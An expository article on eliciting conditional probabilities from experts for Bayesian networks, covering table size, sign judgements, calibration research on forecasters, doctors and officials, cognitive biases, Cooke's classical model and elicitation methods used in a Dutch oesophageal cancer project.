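# Eliciting probabilities from domain experts: numerical assessment, sign judgements and staged quantification

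## What a Bayesian network asks of an expert

Probability elicitation means using a set procedure to obtain probability judgements from a person for use in a model. Model builders in medicine, ecology, engineering and risk analysis use it when no dataset contains the numbers they need. The established procedures come from decision analysis and take a lot of time for each number. This became a serious problem when Bayesian networks came into use in the late 1980s, because just one of these models can need hundreds or thousands of probabilities.

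For example, the Antoni van Leeuwenhoekhuis, a Dutch cancer hospital, treats about a hundred patients a year for cancer of the oesophagus. Its doctors chose the therapy by a standard protocol based on a few variables, and about 80% of patients responded well. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes an attempt to do better with a model of the individual patient's tumour, its spread and the likely effects of each therapy. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the patient records the team collected were too few for reliable estimates, so the team kept them for testing the model later. A thorough literature search found hardly any figures that fitted the model. The team therefore had to rely on the knowledge and clinical experience of two oncologists for a model that needed almost 3,000 probabilities.

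### Three variables and six numbers

These numbers are conditional probabilities, each the probability of one thing given that another holds. For example, one might be the probability that a patient recovers given that she had the treatment. The notation is Pr(b | a), where a is the condition.

When such a number comes from a person, it expresses a belief. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) sets out the subjectivist view, on which a probability is a degree of belief in a proposition and no correct value exists in the world to compare it with. An oncologist who says 70% is reporting how strongly she expects something. She may have good grounds for that expectation, and later events may support or undermine it, but the figure is not a measurement.

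A Bayesian network organises many such numbers. It is a directed graph of uncertain variables in which each variable has probabilities conditional on its direct predecessors, called its parents. The arrows may not form a loop. Renooij and van der Gaag, in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks*, use a very small example, A → B ← C, with three yes/no variables. They attach no meaning to the letters, but to make the numbers easier to follow, here a means "the patient has the treatment", c means "the patient has a second illness" and b means "the patient recovers".

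A and C have no parents, so each needs one number: Pr(a) = 0.8 and Pr(c) = 0.3. B has two parents and needs a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values:

| Treatment (A) | Second illness (C) | Probability of recovery (b) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.6 |
| no | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | 0.9 |
| no | no | 0.5 |

The probability of not recovering is whatever remains up to 1, so nobody has to ask for it. That makes six numbers in all.

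These six probabilities determine every other probability about the three variables. Weighting each row of the table by the share of patients who fall in it gives the overall chance of recovery: 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.4 + 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.742. We can also infer in the opposite direction to the arrows. Among patients who recover, 0.648 / 0.742, or about 87%, had the treatment, compared with 80% of all patients.

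The absence of an arrow between A and C means that having a second illness makes no difference to whether a patient gets the treatment. Without that assumption, the eight combinations of the three yes/no variables would need seven probabilities instead of six. The reduction is much greater in larger networks. The part of the oesophagus model that describes the tumour has 40 variables. Even if all of them were yes/no, a full list of their combinations would have about a trillion entries, whereas the network needs about a thousand probabilities.

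### Why records and published studies fall short

A thousand probabilities is still a lot to find. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, observes that databases are often incomplete, biased, or too small to support reliable estimates. In the small example, only about six of every 100 patients are both untreated and ill with something else, so 100 records would provide only about six from which to estimate the 0.4 in the second row. Each further parent divides the same patients among more rows.

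Published studies fail in a different way, by reporting the wrong conditional probability. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, describe a toy network in which needle sharing, intercourse and condom use affect HIV infection. The table for infection must give the probability of infection for each of the eight combinations of those three factors. Morbidity tables give the prevalence of infection, 0.005 in the US population, and statistics on infected people can give the share who had shared needles. Both figures are useful, but neither is one of those eight probabilities.

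Arithmetic can only partly repair the mismatch. Suppose a study of recovered patients found that 87% of them had had the treatment. Combined with the overall rates of treatment and recovery, this gives a 0.81 probability of recovery given treatment, by Bayes' theorem. But the table has two rows for treated patients, one with a second illness and one without, and 0.81 is only the average of the two, weighted 0.3 and 0.7. The probabilities in those rows could be 0.6 and 0.9, or they could be 0.39 and 0.99, which would describe a very different disease. Somebody who knows such patients has to judge which pair is nearer the truth.

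Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* that model builders can estimate the tables from observations when representative data exist. They say experts are needed when data are scarce, when the variables capture judgements peculiar to one organisation, or when the model has to exist before enough observations accumulate.

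AI risk analysis is a recent field that meets these conditions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks for judging when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous, using expert opinion where historical data are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a later review by some of the same authors, lists the growth of the tables and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles. It adds that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data.

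### How the table grows

A yes/no variable with n yes/no parents has 2ⁿ combinations of parent values, and the expert must give a probability for each. Two parents require four probabilities, and five require 32. Adding a parent doubles the number of questions because it splits each existing one in two, including those the expert has already answered.

The table is larger still when variables have more than two values. Perkusich and colleagues give the general count. If a variable has r values and its parents have q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₚ values, the table has r × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₚ entries. The probabilities in each row must sum to 1, so the expert must supply (r − 1) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₚ of them. A three-valued variable with three three-valued parents has 81 entries, and the expert must supply 54 of them.

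In the oesophagus model, the largest table that required judgement had 80 entries, for the result of an ultrasound examination from inside the oesophagus. The table for the stage of the cancer had 144 entries, but none had to be estimated because the stage follows by rule from the depth and spread of the tumour. By the time of *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013), this part of the model had 42 variables and 932 probabilities.

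Elicitations with a formal protocol tend to be far smaller. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, describe two in which experts supplied the values for every probability table. One concerned food security in the Australian state of Victoria and took 48 values from five experts. The other concerned pollinating insects in Britain and took 32 values from ten experts, who gave a best estimate and an interval for each value, in two rounds. The pollinator team had planned to give each parent variable more than two states but reduced this to two so that the experts could finish in time. Bee abundance had three parents, so its table covered eight combinations of parent states, where three states each would have given 27.

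Drawing the graph is also slow. The oesophagus team spent about two years on theirs, with one two-hour interview every two or three weeks. Even so, the literature fairly consistently reports that people can draw the graph but struggle to supply the numbers. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) describes filling in the tables as the most burdensome stage for the experts. One response is to assume a simple rule for how parents combine, which reduces each table to a few numbers per parent, and another is to ask for something other than numbers.

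### What an expert can say

An expert who knows a good deal about recovery may still be reluctant to give a probability such as 0.9. Renooij reports that experts dislike writing down numbers for their beliefs because a number suggests an accuracy they feel they cannot provide. They can answer in at least four ways, and the small network shows how these differ.

A point is a single figure, such as a probability of 0.9 that treated patients without a second illness recover. An interval gives bounds on a probability, such as 0.8 and 0.95. A comparison ranks two probabilities without fixing either, as when the expert says that treated patients recover more often if they have no second illness. A sign gives the direction of the influence along an arrow. A plus on A → B means that treatment makes recovery more likely, whether or not the patient has a second illness, and a minus on C → B means that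 a second illness makes recovery less likely, whether or not the patient is treated. A sign is a stricter commitment than the everyday phrase "makes more likely" suggests, but in this network each sign amounts to two comparisons.

For a binary variable with five binary parents, an expert has to give five signs, compared with 32 probabilities. With ten parents, it is ten signs compared with 1,024 probabilities.

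The signs also give much less information than the numbers. In the example, the two signs establish that treated patients without a second illness do best and untreated patients with one do worst. They don't establish whether patients with both the treatment and the second illness do better than patients with neither, because the two influences act in opposite directions and the signs don't record which is stronger. The table does, with recovery rates of 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. The signs also don't determine the rates themselves, since 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% would fit them as well as the rates in the table do.

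Druzdzel and van der Gaag treat all four kinds of answer in the same way, as ruling out some of the probability distributions that the variables could have. A point estimate rules out nearly all of them and a sign rules out fewer. An expert who gives a figure for one row and a direction for another also narrows the possibilities.

### Coherence and calibration

Once an expert has given numbers, there are two quite different ways for them to be wrong.

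A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Suppose an expert puts the probability of recovery at 0.6 for treated patients with a second illness and 0.9 for those without one, then separately puts it at 0.95 for all treated patients. These answers are incoherent because the probability for all treated patients is a weighted average of the other two, so it can't exceed 0.9. A simpler error is to give probabilities for the values of one variable that add up to more than 100%, which is common enough that elicitors check for it immediately.

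Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard example that, of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% should happen in the long run. One miss doesn't show poor calibration, but if someone assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, as in an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, something is wrong with the assessments.

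An expert's probabilities can be coherent without being calibrated, as a Bayesian network shows. Each entry in the table for B concerns a different group of patients, and no law of probability links one group's recovery rate to another's. Any six numbers between 0 and 1 would therefore make a coherent A-B-C network. An expert could put 0.9 on a group in which 60 patients out of 100 recover, or reverse the whole table so that the treatment appears to harm every group, and no consistency check would detect the error.

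Real judgements show a similar but smaller gap between coherence and calibration. *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* reports an experiment in which people judged the chance that a stock would reach a given price and also gave ranges for its future price. Their answers were coherent and internally consistent, but in most cases slightly miscalibrated. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster always expects to be well calibrated. This expectation comes from the forecaster's own probabilities, so it holds whether or not those probabilities are accurate. An expert's confidence in a coherent set of numbers is therefore weak evidence for them.

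Calibration is not enough either. A doctor who gave every patient in the example a 74.2% chance of recovery would be well calibrated, because that is the overall recovery rate, but would tell the model builder nothing about how treatment or a second illness affects recovery.

In practice, calibration matters more than coherence but is harder to check. Anyone can test coherence during the interview with a pocket calculator. Checking calibration requires outcomes, and Renooij points out that the events in a network are often unobservable. Even when they are observable, the reason for asking an expert was usually that outcomes had not been recorded. To understand why experts find it hard to give numerical probabilities, it therefore makes sense to look at how well they do in fields that record outcomes, as well as how the questions are asked and how many there are.

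Signs seem to avoid much of this difficulty. Renooij and van der Gaag write that experts need considerably less effort to specify signs than numbers, and treat this as already known. The claim is plausible but needs evidence, as does the further claim that experts get directions right more often than magnitudes. Even if both hold, signs do not settle the case of the patient with the treatment and the second illness. It remains unclear how much of a finished model can rest on signs, and when someone has to go back to the expert for numbers.

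## How well experts' probabilities match what happens

Researchers measure calibration by collecting many probability judgements about statements they can check. They group the statements by the probability given, for example putting all those from 60% to 69% together, and count how many in each group turned out to be true. An assessor is overconfident if only 70% of their "80%" statements are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

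Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed this research in 1976 and found that weather forecasters are quite well calibrated but most other people aren't. The usual error is overconfidence, which also makes people's ranges too narrow. When people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside it in 20% to 50% of cases. In a 1981 version of the review, they added that overconfidence increases as the task gets harder.

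An experiment by Oskamp, described in the 1976 review, shows that overconfidence can depend on how difficult the judgement is. He gave 200 personality-test profiles, half from psychiatric patients and half from patients with purely medical complaints, to psychology students, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists. They had to say which kind of patient each profile came from and how sure they were. All three groups were overconfident overall. In their first session, for example, the students were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, however, all the groups were slightly underconfident. They were right 87% of the time, with 83% confidence.

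The choice of questions can also make people look worse than they are. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If a test has only a few questions and several are misleading like this one, nobody can do well. The best evidence therefore comes from studies with many questions, or from people's ordinary work.

### Weather forecasters

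Forecasters have attached degrees of confidence to their predictions for more than a century. In 1906 the government astronomer for Western Australia published results for 1,951 forecasts. Those he marked "almost certain" were right 98.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those he marked "doubtful".

In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. By 1967–68, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in forecasts from across the US was only 3 percentage points for the nearest forecast period and 5 points for the third, according to data collected by the US Weather Bureau. Allan Murphy, a researcher on weather forecasting,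 credited the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and the fact that these were real forecasts, not answers in an experiment. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, likewise concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily maximum and minimum temperatures.

The calibration of weather forecasts can depend on how the predicted event is defined. In a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether "precipitation" included traces of less than a hundredth of an inch. If it did, the probabilities in the twelve-hour forecasts were too low, and if it did not, they were well calibrated. An expert who defines a variable slightly differently from the model builder can therefore give a probability that is accurate under the expert's definition but wrong for the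 model.

### Doctors

Doctors also judge the same kind of event repeatedly, but much less accurately. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, found that physicians treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia. Popular accounts of research on this question give second-hand figures for the size of the error. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* reports that doctors were 88% confident on average about patients of whom 20% had pneumonia. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, quoting the book *Risk Intelligence*, gives 90% and about 15%.

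The physicians in the clinic were sensitive to differences in how strongly symptoms indicate pneumonia, and they appeared to use the overall frequency of the disease correctly. Their probabilities were too high but still carried information about which patients were more likely to be ill.

More recent surveys have larger samples but use written cases. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about four such cases. They compared the answers with ranges from published research:

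| Condition | Before the test: median answer (evidence) | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every median is too high, and most of the error was present before the test. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among 414 family physicians in Istanbul, across six conditions. The doctors' estimates were closest for COVID-19, with a median of 99% after a positive test, compared with 95.4% based on the evidence. Ataç and colleagues attribute this to the health ministry's regularly updated guidance.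 Despite this guidance, the doctors still gave a 50% chance of infection after a negative test.

The surveys may exaggerate the problem. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* reanalysed the American data to find the relative weights that the doctors' answers implied for overtreating and undertreating patients. The ratio was about 16 for pneumonia, close to the 14.7 derived from earlier research on doctors' attitudes to those two errors. The researchers suggest that a blunt questionnaire could have inflated the probabilities, while the underlying attitudes to risk were realistic. This is a fair defence of the doctors, but a Bayesian network needs the probability on its own. If a doctor has already raised it to allow for the danger of missing a case, every calculation that uses it will be wrong.

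### National security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) presents the largest public set of probability estimates from national security practitioners. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who together made 63,130 judgements. Most of the questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

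When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman also calculated a Brier score for each official, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. They could reliably tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

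The officials in Friedman's survey answered quickly. Studies of the forecasts that intelligence agencies produce have had mixed results, and Friedman cites one by Mandel and Barnes in which 1,514 Canadian forecasts were systematically underconfident. Analysts who have time to work through a question may therefore be too cautious. Experts who fill in hundreds of table entries are probably more like Friedman's officials, because they can give each entry only a minute or two.

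Letting people answer in words also doesn't help much. When some officials used the US intelligence community's standard phrases instead of percentages, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

### What the good cases have in common

Weather forecasters find out within a day or so whether they were right, and they make another forecast the next day. They also have a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which the frequency of an event gives them a starting point. For example, they can look up how often it rains in Hartford in March.

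A doctor at a clinic sees many patients with coughs but may never hear what happened to those who went home. The reference class is also harder to define, because the frequency of pneumonia among people with a cough depends on who comes to the clinic. Ataç and colleagues note that Turkish family physicians usually have no up-to-date figures for how common major diseases are. Friedman's officials were in an even worse position, because most had never received explicit feedback on their probabilities and the questions had little in common with one another.

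This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't show which condition matters most because the forecasters have all of them at once. Lichtenstein and colleagues were unsure whether to credit training, experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity forecasters deal with.

Most entries in a Bayesian network's tables meet none of these conditions. In the oesophagus example, patients fall into so many combinations of tumour size, spread and therapy that an oncologist may see only a few of any one kind.

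### How the numbers go wrong

Renooij distinguishes biases that come from an expert's personal interests from those that come from the way people process information. In the first kind, for example, an expert gives too confident a figure because he feels experts ought to be certain. The elicitor can often deal with this by explaining that she wants an honest assessment, not a promise. The second kind is harder to remove. It comes from rules of thumb that work well most of the time, and the expert is usually unaware of using them.

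**Availability** means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Detmer and colleagues asked surgeons to estimate the death rate for their hospital's entire surgical service. The average estimate from surgeons in high-mortality specialties, such as neurosurgery, was more than double that from surgeons in low-mortality specialties, because they had different patients to remember. A specialist at a referral hospital has the same problem when estimating a model's probabilities for ordinary patients.

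**Anchoring** means starting from an initial value and adjusting too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, even though the number was obviously irrelevant. When an expert fills in a probability table, the previous row is a much more reasonable starting point, so it could easily influence the answer at least as much. The differences between rows would then be too small.

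**Representativeness** means judging probability by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman told people that a man called Dick came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and described him without giving any clue to his profession. The median estimate that he was an engineer was 50%, when it should have been 30%. People judged only whether Dick sounded more like an engineer or a lawyer and ignored how many of each were in the group, an error called base-rate neglect. In a network, the base rates are the probabilities of the variables without parents. An expert who neglects them when judging a single patient may also estimate them poorly.

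Base-rate neglect goes together with **confusing a conditional probability with its inverse**. Morgan and colleagues described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, meaning that everyone with the disease tests positive, as do 5% of people without it. They asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Out of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so the correct answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The median answer was 95%, and the Istanbul doctors gave the same median. Respondents seem to have reasoned that if 5% of healthy people test positive, then 5% of people who test positive are healthy. Ataç and colleagues point out that the technical terms may have confused some of them.

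Confusing a conditional probability with its inverse matters for Bayesian networks because the arrows usually run from a disease to its symptoms. The expert therefore has to estimate how many pneumonia patients have a cough, which is most of them. In daily practice, a doctor judges how many patients with a cough have pneumonia, which is a much smaller share. If she gives that number by mistake, it will still look reasonable.

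The wording of a question also affects the probabilities people give. Friedman gave half of his respondents a statement and the other half its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%. Over 280 questions, the sums averaged 110%, and 244 of them were above 100%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. Renooij recommends preparing questions about both an event and its complement, to suppress overconfidence and overestimation. For example, the expert would also be asked for the probability that the patient doesn't recover, even though the model builder could work it out by subtraction.

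### What training can do

Feedback improves calibration, at least on the task that people practise. In a 1958 experiment by Adams and Adams, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their own calibration results after each of five sessions. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy fell by 48%. In a control group of six people who didn't see these results, it rose by 36%.

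People can become better calibrated without knowing more. Oskamp had students use personality profiles to tell psychiatric patients from medical ones. He taught one group some simple rules for reading the profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. He showed another group their calibration results, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74%, closer to their accuracy, which stayed at 68%.

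Friedman tried a much quicker method. Randomly selected officials in his study spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better with less extreme answers. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Their average was still worse than the score they would have got by answering 50% every time.

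Such advice can also make estimates worse. Friedman suggests treating an outcome that seems unlikely as having a chance nearer 40% than 10%. That may be sensible for his questions, which often had surprising answers. But the American practitioners put the chance of breast cancer in a woman without symptoms at 5%, when the evidence supports a figure of 0.2% to 0.3%. Moving their estimate towards 50% would make it much less accurate. Many probabilities in a medical network are also very small.

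Training in assessing probabilities does not carry over reliably from one task to another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that it generalised modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their subjects used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training. Renooij advises basing part of the training on events whose frequencies the elicitor can check, so that experts see their own biases. She also recommends practice on probabilities from the network's own domain, even though the events there are often unobservable and so allow no feedback. She warns that confronting experts with too many of their mistakes can discourage them.

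### Cooke's classical model

An analyst can measure how good each expert is and rely more on the best, instead of trying to improve them all. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known method for this, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Experts answer questions about quantities that interest the analyst, and also calibration (or "seed") questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will.

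For each quantity, the expert gives three values: a 5% quantile, which the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the shares of true values that fall into the bands should in the long run be p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst compares these with the actual shares, s, using

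I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

which is zero when s and p are identical and grows as they move apart. For N calibration questions, the calibration score is

1 − F₃(2N · I(s, p)),

where F₃ is the chi-squared distribution function with 3 degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do at least as badly as this one. It assumes that the questions are independent of each other.

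Suppose there are 10 questions. Two true values fall below the expert's 5% quantile, three fall in each of the middle bands, and two fall above the 95% quantile, so s = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Then

I = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.311,

2N · I is about 6.22, and the score is about 0.10.

Four of this expert's ten 90% ranges missed the true value, but a statistical test at the usual 5% level wouldn't reject the hypothesis that she is well calibrated, because ten questions are too few to be sure. Her score would have been 0.83 with one miss at each end and four values in each middle band, and about 0.002 with three misses at each end.

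An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the product of the two scores determines each expert's weight, and that experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

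Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies of this kind, in which 530 experts assessed 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the test at the 5% level. Unlike Friedman's officials, these experts had gone through a selection process and answered questions about their own subject, so their results are more relevant to elicitation for a model.

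### Does weighting the experts help?

To test the weights fairly, the analyst must calculate them from some of the calibration questions and try them on the rest. Cooke and colleagues used 80% of the questions to set the weights and repeated this for every possible split. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted combination had a better combined score than an equal-weight average. If the methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more such results would be about 2 in 10 million.

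The weighted combinations had the advantage because their ranges were narrower. Their calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for the equal-weight combinations. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5, so the loss is small, but calibration alone is no reason to prefer the weights here.

The combined score is also the classical model's own measure of success. A more independent test is how close the combined median comes to the true value, which the scoring doesn't reward. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the weighted combination and 1.46 times as large as those from an equal-weight average of the full distributions. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, and the weights reduced the remaining error by about 12%.

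Critics of performance weighting, including Wilson and Winkler, have questioned whether an expert's score reflects a lasting trait of the expert. The score might depend on tiredness, distraction or which questions were asked, and an expert who did well on the calibration questions might then do no better on the ones that matter. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were only noise, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

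This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise may explain the results for about a fifth of the panels. It is weaker evidence for any one set of weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of dividing the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues accept that this kind of test supports the method but not any specific combination of experts.

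The classical model doesn't transfer directly to Bayesian networks, because it scores quantiles of quantities, and an entry in a probability table is a single conditional probability. The elicitor can turn the entry into a quantity by asking for a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile for how many of 100 treated patients with a second illness would recover. The calibration questions could then be about similar groups for which a registry has figures. But this triples the number of answers, to almost 9,000 for the oesophagus model. A good score would also be evidence only that the expert's ranges are generally about the right width, and any particular entry could still be wrong.

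## Ways of asking for a number and the time they take

An elicitor can ask an expert for a percentage. Decision analysts have also developed procedures meant to make the answer less biased or easier to give. The expert may mark a line, count imaginary patients, or choose between bets from which the elicitor works out the probability. The time each answer takes varies greatly between procedures. This hardly matters for a model with ten probabilities, but it ruled out the slower procedures for the oesophageal cancer network, which has thousands of probabilities.

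### Marking a line and counting patients

A probability scale is a line with a few labelled points, such as 0, 50 and 100. The expert marks where she thinks the probability lies, and the mark's distance from 0 gives the number. This is meant to let her think in proportions instead of figures. The method is quick and needs little explanation, but it works badly near the ends. On a line 10 centimetres long, 1% lies a millimetre from the end and 0.1% a tenth of a millimetre, so nobody can mark the difference. Experts who mark several probabilities on the same line also tend to space them evenly because that looks tidy, a bias psychologists call the spacing effect.

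The frequency format turns the question into a count, for example "Out of 100 such patients, how many will be able to swallow only liquids?" People register the frequency of events with little conscious effort, so a count should be easier to recall than an abstract probability. The format should also make it harder to confuse a conditional probability with its inverse, because the question states which group the expert is counting within. But the expert needs to have seen enough such patients to imagine a hundred of them.

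### Choosing between bets

A probability wheel is a disc with an adjustable red section and a spinning pointer. The elicitor asks the expert which is more likely, for example, that the pointer stops on red or that a patient recovers. If she picks recovery, the elicitor enlarges the red section, and if she picks red, he shrinks it. When she can no longer choose between them, the red share of the disc is her probability that the patient recovers.

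In the lottery method, the expert compares two gambles with the same prizes. *Probabilities for a Probabilistic Network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2001) gives an example from the oesophagus project. In the first lottery, the expert wins a two-week holiday if a patient's tumour is longer than 10 centimetres and a chocolate bar if it isn't. In the second, she wins the holiday with probability p and the chocolate bar with probability 1 − p. The elicitor changes p until the expert has no preference between the lotteries.

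Let q be her probability that the tumour is longer than 10 centimetres, and let H and C be the values she puts on the holiday and the chocolate. At the point of indifference,

qH + (1 − q)C = pH + (1 − p)C,

which simplifies to (q − p)(H − C) = 0. She prefers the holiday, so H − C isn't zero, and q must equal p. The values of the prizes drop out, so the elicitor doesn't need to know how much she likes holidays.

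The expert never has to name a number, which suits people who have no clear sense of what 15% means. But the derivation assumes that she maximises her expected gain, and that the holiday is worth the same to her however long the tumour is. The second assumption may well fail, because an oncologist may not want to win a holiday as a result of a patient having a large tumour.

The method is also slow. Even if each choice halves the range of possible values, it takes five choices to narrow a probability to a range about 3 percentage points wide. A network with 900 probabilities would need 4,500 choices.

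### Which procedure is most accurate?

These methods are hard to compare because nobody can observe an expert's real belief to see which answer came closest to it. Wang, Dash and Druzdzel (2001), in *A Method for Evaluating Elicitation Schemes for Probabilities*, avoided this problem by training their own experts. They had 28 graduate students play a computer game for half an hour, in which a cat chased a mouse. The students didn't know the probabilities of the cat moving in each direction, which depended on the mouse's colour and position, the cat's mood and which of two buttons the student pressed.

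The program recorded everything each student saw, typically 400 to 800 moves. If the cat had gone left in 12 of the 20 moves a student saw under one combination of conditions, the right answer for that student was close to 0.6, even if the program was using a different probability. The researchers then asked for the probabilities in three ways: as plain numbers, with a wheel, and with a scaled bar. The bar was the most accurate and the quickest.

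For continuous quantities, such as a future price, the elicitor can fix a probability and ask for the matching value, or fix a value and ask for its probability. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports that fixing the value was slightly but consistently better and a little faster, and that most participants preferred it. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled what information people saw and found that their sense of a distribution could be highly accurate, but that this depended strongly on how they were asked.

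These experiments suggest that slower methods aren't necessarily more accurate. But they tested people on games and simple quantities. The students in the game had seen hundreds of examples of what they were judging, whereas an oncologist filling in a table has often seen very few.

### A year of failed attempts

The two oncologists who supplied the numbers for the oesophagus network had little or no experience of putting probabilities on their knowledge. The team first showed them the questions in mathematical notation, such as

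Pr(Passage = liquid | Circumference = circular ∧ Shape = polypoid ∧ Length > 10 cm),

which is the probability that a patient can swallow only liquids, given a polyp-shaped tumour that encircles the oesophagus and is more than 10 centimetres long. The experts found it confusing to work out which side of the bar held the condition, and this didn't improve over successive interviews.

The experts also disliked the scale, a line with three labelled points, which they said gave them "very little to go by". The team asked them to mark every probability for one group of patients on the same line, so that they could compare their answers. For swallowing, this meant four marks, one each for solid food, puréed food, liquids and nothing at all. The experts' marks showed signs of the spacing effect.

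The experts also couldn't picture 100 patients with one particular combination of features, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. The lotteries were hard to imagine too, because they involved rare or unethical situations. Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, add that the experts did not want to gamble with their patients' health, even hypothetically.

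The team tried these methods on and off for more than a year without success. In *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (2002), van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues think more training would have prevented some of the problems, but they concluded that the slower methods would have taken too long for several thousand probabilities even with well-trained experts.

### Text fragments beside a scale

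The team then designed its own method, writing out each probability as a short question about one patient. For example, if a patient has a polyp-shaped tumour less than 5 centimetres long, how likely is it that the tumour has grown into the muscle layer of the oesophagus wall but no further? The expert judges a likelihood instead of a number of patients, and so doesn't have to imagine a hundred of them.

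Beside each question was a vertical line with both words and numbers:

| Word on the scale | Number on the scale |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

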